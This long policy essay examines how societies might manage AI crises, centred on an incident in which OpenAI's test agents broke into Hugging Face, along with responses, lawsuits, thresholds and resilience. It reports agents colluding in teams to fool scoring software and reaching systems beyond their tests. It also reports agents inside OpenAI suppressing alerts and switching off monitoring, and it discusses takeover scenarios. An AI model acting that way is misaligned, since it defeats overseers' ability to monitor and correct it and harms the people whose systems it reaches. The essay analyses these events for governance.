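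The investigators came from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, apart from the removals they noted, it cut nothing important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI had detected the attack or what it planned to change. They acknowledge that, in some editorial decisions, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

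That admission is unusually frank, and it is a good reason to want investigators who can act without being invited. A commenter on LessWrong's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data.

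### Had OpenAI got used to the warning signs?

In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On July 5, after the agents' activity crashed a shared service, the security team opened an incident. It repaired the service and let the tests resume, and the agents were in contact again within days.

This resembles the last step in Vaughan's sequence, when the shuttle flies again after a review, except that NASA's managers knew about the damaged seals and had decided to accept them. According to OpenAI, the people in charge on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. If so, the failure was closer to Three Mile Island, where the organisation had the information but it never reached the people who could act on it.

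OpenAI had also run these tests without the monitoring software it used elsewhere, which checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate afterwards, knowing what to look for, so it may be optimistic. Still, it suggests that OpenAI had a useful precaution but did not use it where the agents had the fewest other restrictions.

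### Warning shot or publicity stunt?

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. At first it said little more, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days later, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for the details and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. On August 26, OpenAI published a full technical report and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

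By then many people had decided that the attack did not matter. Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism* describes the replies its writer got on the social network Bluesky. Some people said the attack was marketing, while others said that software has no intentions, or that the models were only imitating hacker stories from their training data. The writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

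Like critics on social media, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins suspected marketing. He told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was "very obviously" publicity first and an apology second. He may be right about its tone. But Hugging Face had reported the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI admitted its part, and a company has little reason to announce that it has been hacked just to help advertise another company. The other two objections may be true, but they are not reassuring. If the agents had learned their behaviour from stories, for example, that did not make Hugging Face's data any safer.

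Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had expected to find a few agents acting separately, but found large teams whose members would risk failing their own tasks to help the group. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating involved one agent altering a test. Compared with that, she felt this incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover. She thought another jump that size might lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and expected them to be capable of this within about six months.

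"More than half of the way" is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance. Cotra's argument about future warnings is stronger. These agents were trying to fool scoring software and made little effort to hide from people. A more careful group might leave much less evidence, and a company could keep its findings to itself. Cotra therefore doubts that another warning this clear will come before it is too late. If she is right, people who wait for a second accident to confirm the first could wait too long.

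### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused one kind of training on the newest models it meant to release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which models at or above a certain level of ability use tools. For the most severe alerts, the company expects staff to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also set clearer rules on who can halt a run and who can approve a restart. The 30-minute rule directly addresses the problem Vaughan described, because anyone who wants to continue has to show that it is safe.

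These are real and costly changes. They pass the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, since OpenAI tightened its rules after learning something about safety. However, the slowdown was narrow, because researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and a successor two months later. The company's reason for restarting its largest run will be more revealing. Restarting because smaller tests went well would suggest that it has learned from the accident, while restarting because a rival released a new model would suggest that it hasn't.

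OpenAI's older rules are harder to assess. Under its safety framework, if a model reaches "critical" ability in cyberattack, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer pointed out that the break-in seemed to fit the framework's description of such a model, but OpenAI didn't reply when asked whether it did. The company later rated Astra "critical" and released it with limits on who could use its strongest cyber abilities. This may have been within the rules, but OpenAI judges both how dangerous a model is and whether the safeguards are good enough, much as Boeing's employees helped to certify Boeing's aircraft.

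Security measures may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test, and that researchers expect similar incidents even with better controls. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI relies on monitoring more than on any other reform. The company deserves credit for finding and disclosing the problem, but an absence of alerts is now weaker evidence of safety than it was in August.

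### California's lawsuit

On November 16, four months after the attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had told the public about only 27 of these cases.

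If these figures are right, they are the strongest sign so far that losing control of agents had become routine. But they come from one side of a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on them. Their significance also depends on what counts as an incident, since the 80 could include minor cases that harmed nobody. Such cases can still be warnings, as NASA's damaged seals were, even though most of them caused no harm.

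OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. OpenAI published a long account of its own failures, and if that account mainly helps the case against it, other companies may publish less about theirs.

Bonta is asking for court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the practices in question, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If the court instead found that the defendants had misled a million users, and counted each user as a separate violation, it would be $5 billion.

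In Tan's terms, the lawsuit is an attempt to penalise the company that takes a risk but not its rivals. A $400,000 penalty would be far too small to affect a race between companies with billions in revenue. The court orders and the surrender of profits could matter much more. But if only OpenAI has to change, its competitors may gain ground and the race may not slow down.

### The November outages

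Much more disruptive failures occurred in the week of the lawsuit. Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the failures had drawn attention to AI, but that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused the disruption to its services.

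Five failures in a week could easily be a coincidence, even if they look like a pattern. If outages on this scale happen independently, once a week on average, a week with five or more will occur by chance about once every five years. People remember that week and forget the quiet ones, just as the engineers before the Challenger launch focused on the flights with damaged seals.

The outages were far more noticeable to the public than the break-in, but the break-in revealed much more about AI. The outages left passengers grounded, while the attack on Hugging Face reached five datasets that most people had never heard of. Anyone who judged the danger by the amount of disruption would have misjudged both events, and might have demanded action after the outages even though nobody had found an AI at fault.

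AI was indirectly connected to the outages. It has found so many security flaws that organisations are rushing to repair them, and hurried repairs can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such repairs. Tighter control of AI agents might have prevented the break-in, but it would not have prevented the agency's outage. The agency needed a safer way to install repairs that was still fast enough to close the flaws before an attacker could use them.

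## How could a society manage a disaster that is presented as a success?

Crisis management normally begins when someone in authority declares a crisis. This was easy when flights were grounded in November, because something had visibly stopped working. If a harmful change also makes people richer or saves them time, someone has to declare a crisis while the official figures are improving. The people who gain from the change will dispute that declaration, often sincerely.

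The Groningen gas field in the Netherlands is a real example. It heated most Dutch homes and earned the state about €360 billion over six decades, but extracting the gas caused earthquakes that cracked thousands of houses. After the strongest one, in August 2012, the mining regulator advised cutting production quickly, but production rose the next year and the field stayed open until 2023. Residents could see the damage, but the government that could have declared a crisis was also earning money from the gas.

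Creeping crises are slow threats that never get enough official attention. In 2021, researchers who study them recommended that governments search actively for these threats, prepare legal powers to intervene quickly, and treat each intervention as an experiment that might fail. They admitted that this advice was rather general. Newer proposals for AI are more specific, but most assume that everyone can recognise the crisis.

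In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding global rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. Their paper for Chatham House, a British policy institute, compares earlier crises to find out when a crisis leads to such rules. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to lasting international rules because it hurt all the major powers, people broadly agreed on what had gone wrong, and institutions with enough authority already existed. Covid-19 was just as urgent, but governments blamed one another for it and competed for vaccines.

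A disaster presented as progress would resemble Covid-19 in most of these respects, and might not even seem urgent. It would harm some people while others prospered, and experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Governments therefore cannot count on it to unite people, although much of the preparation Wilkinson and colleagues recommend would still be useful.

### Collingridge's dilemma

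The argument that Orben borrows is half of a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is hard to change once its harms are obvious, but while it is new and easy to change, people don't know enough about its harms to justify changing it.

A technology becomes harder to change as people adapt other things to it. Leaded petrol was one of Collingridge's examples. Car makers designed engines that needed high-octane fuel, and oil companies built refineries to suit, so removing the lead meant changing both. The hypothetical benefits office also adapted to AI when it stopped replacing officials who left and closed its training course.

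Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts, so he recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct, and looking hard for signs of error. His dilemma is only a tendency, since governments phased out CFCs after half a century of use, although by then DuPont and its competitors could offer substitutes. When nobody has a substitute, a society has to prepare while the technology still looks like a success.

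### Thresholds written in advance

Grace pointed out that people have to build their alarms, and one way to do this is to set thresholds in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them for three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. The company's promise to halt development at the "critical" level applies to all three.

This rule had its first serious test in August 2026, when OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached that level in cyberattack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that its training pause lasted two weeks. New monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity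 it monitored. OpenAI accepted the delay and the extra computing on the basis of a suspicion, partly because of the threshold and partly because of the Hugging Face attack.

Critics object that companies move thresholds when those thresholds become inconvenient. OpenAI announced its plan to revise the framework in the same post as the two-week pause, eleven days after it first raised the possibility that Astra was critical. Constantin (2026) reported the plan that day in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two days later, Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assesses models against the thresholds. OpenAI denied this, and Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

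The timing does not prove bad faith. OpenAI said the new framework would combine its stronger safeguards for training and release, so the revision could make the rules stricter. But OpenAI still judges its own models and safeguards, and its leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal advisory group. A law could at least forbid a company from loosening a threshold when one of its models is already close to it.

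A threshold can also come too late. Under one of OpenAI's two definitions, self-improvement becomes critical when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. If "several" means three, the company would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the threshold was met. The other definition, a superhuman AI research scientist, could give an earlier warning but would be easier to dispute.

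OpenAI's framework is designed for harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The benefits office would never cause harm on that scale, so it needs a different kind of threshold. For example, the law could require it to keep enough staff to decide 20,000 claims a year without AI, which would take 100 officials at 200 claims each. If the office had fewer than 100, it would have to train more before automating anything else, even if nobody had proved that the AI was doing harm.

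### What probability should trigger action?

People who set a threshold have to decide how likely a danger must be before they act. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *C* be the cost of acting if it turns out to be a false alarm, and *L* the harm avoided if it is real, after subtracting the cost of the measure. Acting is better on average when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

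*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If *C* = 1 and *L* = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. A government that followed this rule would often act against dangers that did not exist. If it acted on ten unrelated warnings, each with a 2 percent chance of being right, there would be an 82 percent chance that all ten were wrong (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). The policy could still be a good one, but its defenders could not point to any disaster it had prevented.

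Those false alarms may also do more harm than the formula allows for, because people stop believing the government. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a real danger later, and one false alarm now would reduce the effectiveness of the later response from 90 to 60 percent. This adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.3 × 50 = 3 units. A false alarm then does 4 units of harm instead of 1, and the threshold rises from 2 percent to 4/54, or about 7 percent.

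The formula also stops being useful if *L* is infinite, as some people believe it is for human extinction. The threshold then falls to zero, and any probability above zero justifies any measure with a finite cost. That would justify stopping AI because AI might kill everyone, and also justify speeding it up because AI might prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. Even if *L* is finite but very large, the answer could depend on whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten million, and nobody can tell which it is for something that has never happened. It makes more sense to rule out certain risks directly and use the formula to choose among the remaining options.

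People can also disagree about whose harm to count. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* applies the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that anyone has, such as preventing suffering, and reasons that come with a particular role. A president has both, and Nagel thought that reasoning could not remove the tension between them. If *L* is 50 for the president's own country but 1,000 for the world, the threshold is 2 percent for a nationalist and 0.1 percent for someone who counts everyone equally.

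Finally, people who profit from a technology have a motive to exaggerate *C*. The 1973 advertisement for leaded petrol claimed that removing lead would waste 33 times as much oil as the government estimated. If the true value of *C* is 1, exaggerating it 33-fold raises the threshold from 2 to 40 percent. Estimates of cost therefore need as much independent checking as estimates of danger.

### Who should do the measuring?

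In November 2026 OpenAI began to let outside researchers work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and sets out procedures for settling disputes, publishing results and disclosing conflicts of interest. This improves on a six-day visit after an accident, but the researchers still need OpenAI's invitation.

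A public agency could take some measurements without a company's permission. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest monitoring AI systems' behaviour through publicly available services, much as financial regulators look for suspicious trades before inspecting a bank. They consider this a stopgap, since it would reveal little about models that a company uses only internally. Governments can also look for the harm itself. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) draw on a RAND crisis exercise to propose better biological surveillance, which could detect an unusual outbreak even if nobody had noticed that an AI system could help to cause one.

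Independent measurement can also guard against false alarms. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes tests in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is a reason for concern, but these rejections suggest that AI could not yet do the whole job of a researcher. A government that had only one of these results would probably misjudge the situation.

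When a disaster is presented as progress, it may be more important to measure how well institutions work than what AI can do. A hospital could switch off its AI for one day a year, after preparing to protect patients, and record which services its staff could still provide. Auditors could re-examine 500 randomly chosen refusals from the benefits office. Both checks would cost money and find nothing wrong in a good year, so managers are unlikely to do them unless the law requires it.

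### Who can declare an emergency?

In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency", according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). His speech had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency under US law. Before declaring one, the president would have to weigh the danger against an AI boom that is supporting the economy.

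Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict an AI system, and contact other governments. The public AI safety institutes that already exist in several countries would get a formal role in a crisis instead of only studying risks. An automatic trigger is especially useful when the technology is popular, because it doesn't depend on a politician being willing to call the situation a disaster.

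Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged US officials to prepare for AI emergencies as they do for terrorism and pandemics, even though nobody can predict their exact form or timing. Gruetzemacher (2026) still found very little work on what to do once an AI system is outside human control, and proposed plans for containing it and keeping society going in the meantime.

Preparation can also help a society avoid rash decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that the first country to develop it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. If people agree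 on a definition beforehand, they will have less to argue about when time is short.

Emergency powers are easy to abuse and hard to end. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, because presidents kept renewing it. A government with the power to shut down AI systems could use it against a critic's company, or restrict everyone else's AI while keeping its own. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts to set limits and officials to publish what they do. The powers could also expire after, say, 30 days unless the legislature votes to extend them. A slow disaster might need several extensions, and the government would have to present its evidence each time.

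### Would people panic if they knew?

Officials sometimes withhold bad news because they expect people to panic. Enrico Quarantelli, a sociologist who studied disasters from the 1950s onwards, found that panic is rare. He defined panic as fear so strong that people lose control and flee without thinking of others. People in a flood or fire are more likely to look for relatives, help strangers, or stay too long. Some customers in the burning Woolworths, for example, wanted to finish their meals.

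In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argue that powerful people may fear a public panic, cause one, or panic themselves. After Hurricane Katrina, officials in New Orleans believed rumours of widespread violence that later proved largely false or exaggerated. The mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters instead. Officials' fear of the public may therefore have done more harm than much of what the public did.

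Most of this research concerns visible physical dangers, and financial dangers are different. In March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day. Each had a sensible reason to hurry, but together they brought down the bank. A sudden announcement that an AI model was out of control could likewise cause a rush to sell shares, or persuade a rival government to speed up its own programme.

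Wilkinson and colleagues want officials to prepare explanations that win support for a response without causing panic. This is prudent for financial markets, but as a general aim it could give officials an excuse to say too little. People who later learned what had been left out would have less reason to believe the next announcement. Most Americans already tell pollsters they are worried about AI, so an honest warning would hardly shock them. It would be more useful if it also included practical advice, such as which services to stop using and where to get help.

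### Keeping a way back

Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct becomes clearer with the threshold formula. In this invented example, a danger would do 50 units of harm and a measure would prevent all of it, but the measure becomes more expensive as people come to depend on the technology:

| | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm (*C*) | 5 | 15 | 40 |
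| Net harm avoided (*L*) | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Threshold for acting | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Probability that the danger is real | 8% | 25% | 60% |

The evidence gets stronger every time, but the threshold rises faster, so the government never acts. By year 10 the danger is more likely than not, yet every decision to wait has been correct by the formula. If the government had kept trained staff and working alternatives, holding *C* at 15, the threshold in year 10 would be 30 percent, and acting would be clearly worthwhile. The formula doesn't account for this because it compares acting now with never acting, and leaves out how waiting affects later choices.

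RAND researchers have recommended something similar for a whole country. Their "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, would have the United States spend money now to keep its options open. The researchers list five things that nobody yet knows: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether governments could suppress dangerous projects. The best policy depends on the answers. For example, a close danger strengthens the case for buying time, while a distant one favours faster development.

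Their preparations include technology for checking whether other countries are keeping an agreement and "break-glass plans" for emergencies. Clark, who co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, compares current US policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

A government cannot keep every option open, however, and at some point it has to decide which ones it most wants to keep. A moratorium is easiest to enforce while a few companies own most of the advanced chips, so each year of waiting may make enforcement harder. Preparing to sabotage other countries' AI projects would also make it harder to persuade those countries to sign an agreement.

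### Support for those who lose

People are more likely to report a problem if doing so won't ruin them. Many governments pay farmers for animals that officials kill to stop a disease outbreak, partly because farmers might otherwise hide sick animals. The payments have to be high enough to encourage reporting but low enough that nobody profits from an infected herd. An AI law could similarly set lower penalties for companies that promptly disclose a dangerous result and much higher ones for companies that conceal it.

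Workers and customers can also lose from the technology or from measures against it. If the benefits office had to return to human decisions, some disabled people would again wait two months for money they needed immediately. The government could pay them provisionally while they waited. Without these payments, the people the measure was meant to protect would have good reason to oppose it.

Badly designed support can instead help hide the harm. At Minamata, Chisso paid poisoned families "sympathy money" on the condition that they give up any further claim. A payment to people who lose their jobs to AI should therefore leave them free to complain, sue and organise. It should also not depend on the goodwill of the companies that replaced them, or these workers will lose influence as well as wages.

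### What existing laws leave open

American states have begun to require some of these measures. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, list it among recent laws that address loss of control over AI.

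Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, companies have only 72 hours to report and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has gone further on independent measurement with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

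The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53 as California passed it, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could dispute whether such a case must be reported. A gradual loss of human skills clearly does not count. Annual audits may also be too infrequent, since Claude's role in Anthropic's research changed greatly within six months.

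Two further efforts go beyond reporting. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In the same month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

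| Measure | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety rules, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Companies set their own thresholds |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports within 72 hours | What officials must do after a report |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | Changes between audits, and everything before 2028 |
| US–China incident channel | A way to warn a rival | What either country will do next |
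| Proposed ban on superintelligence | A legal limit and a department to enforce it | Where exactly to draw the line, and what other countries do |

A channel between governments works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary. The November 2026 talks in Shenzhen left similar doubts. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement after the talks included this second agreement.

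The proposed ban would rely least on companies' judgement, but it depends on its list of precursor traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) argues that the bill would cover systems people already use. If so, a false alarm would do serious harm by taking away tools people rely on. With a narrow list, though, a company could design a dangerous system that had none of the listed traits. Casar has since called for the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Congress would then have to settle the boundary that Conitzer's working group could not agree on.

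None of the five would have detected the problem in the benefits office. They apply to the companies that develop AI, while the office only uses it, and no AI system there has malfunctioned. A government could require public offices to keep trained staff and test whether they can work without AI, and this would not require a treaty or a definition of superintelligence.

### Would resilience serve better?

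Kapoor and colleagues think society should rely on many defences instead of concentrating on AI models. They call resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so a safeguard inside one company's model would not protect people from other models. Resilience helps whatever the source of the harm. For example, hospitals that can keep working during a cyberattack are safer no matter who launches it.

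Kapoor and colleagues criticise the belief, shared by AI's keenest promoters and some of its strongest critics, that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. This belief leads those critics to concentrate on slowing AI progress. Other people want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but they object when preserving things as they are becomes the goal, as with resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If AI finds new drugs faster than doctors can test them, they would ask how to make testing faster without making it less reliable.

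RAND researchers with quite different interests have both concluded that national AI strategy should give priority to managing risk. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever path AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to national AI strategy because they help a country compete.

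People can agree to build resilience even if they disagree about superintelligence. A sceptic and a pessimist can both support secure hospitals and trained officials. Nobody has to declare a crisis first, so those who benefit from AI have less to dispute. Resilience also helps with ordinary accidents, so less of the money is wasted if the alarm proves false.

But resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from. If a superintelligent system could defeat every defence at once, recovery would be impossible, and only preventing or delaying such a system would help. Kapoor and colleagues think this view of superintelligence is mistaken, so much of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Resilience can also fade unnoticed while everything goes well. The benefits office needs 100 trained officials to decide 20,000 claims by hand, but in a normal year cutting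 their jobs looks like an easy way to save money.
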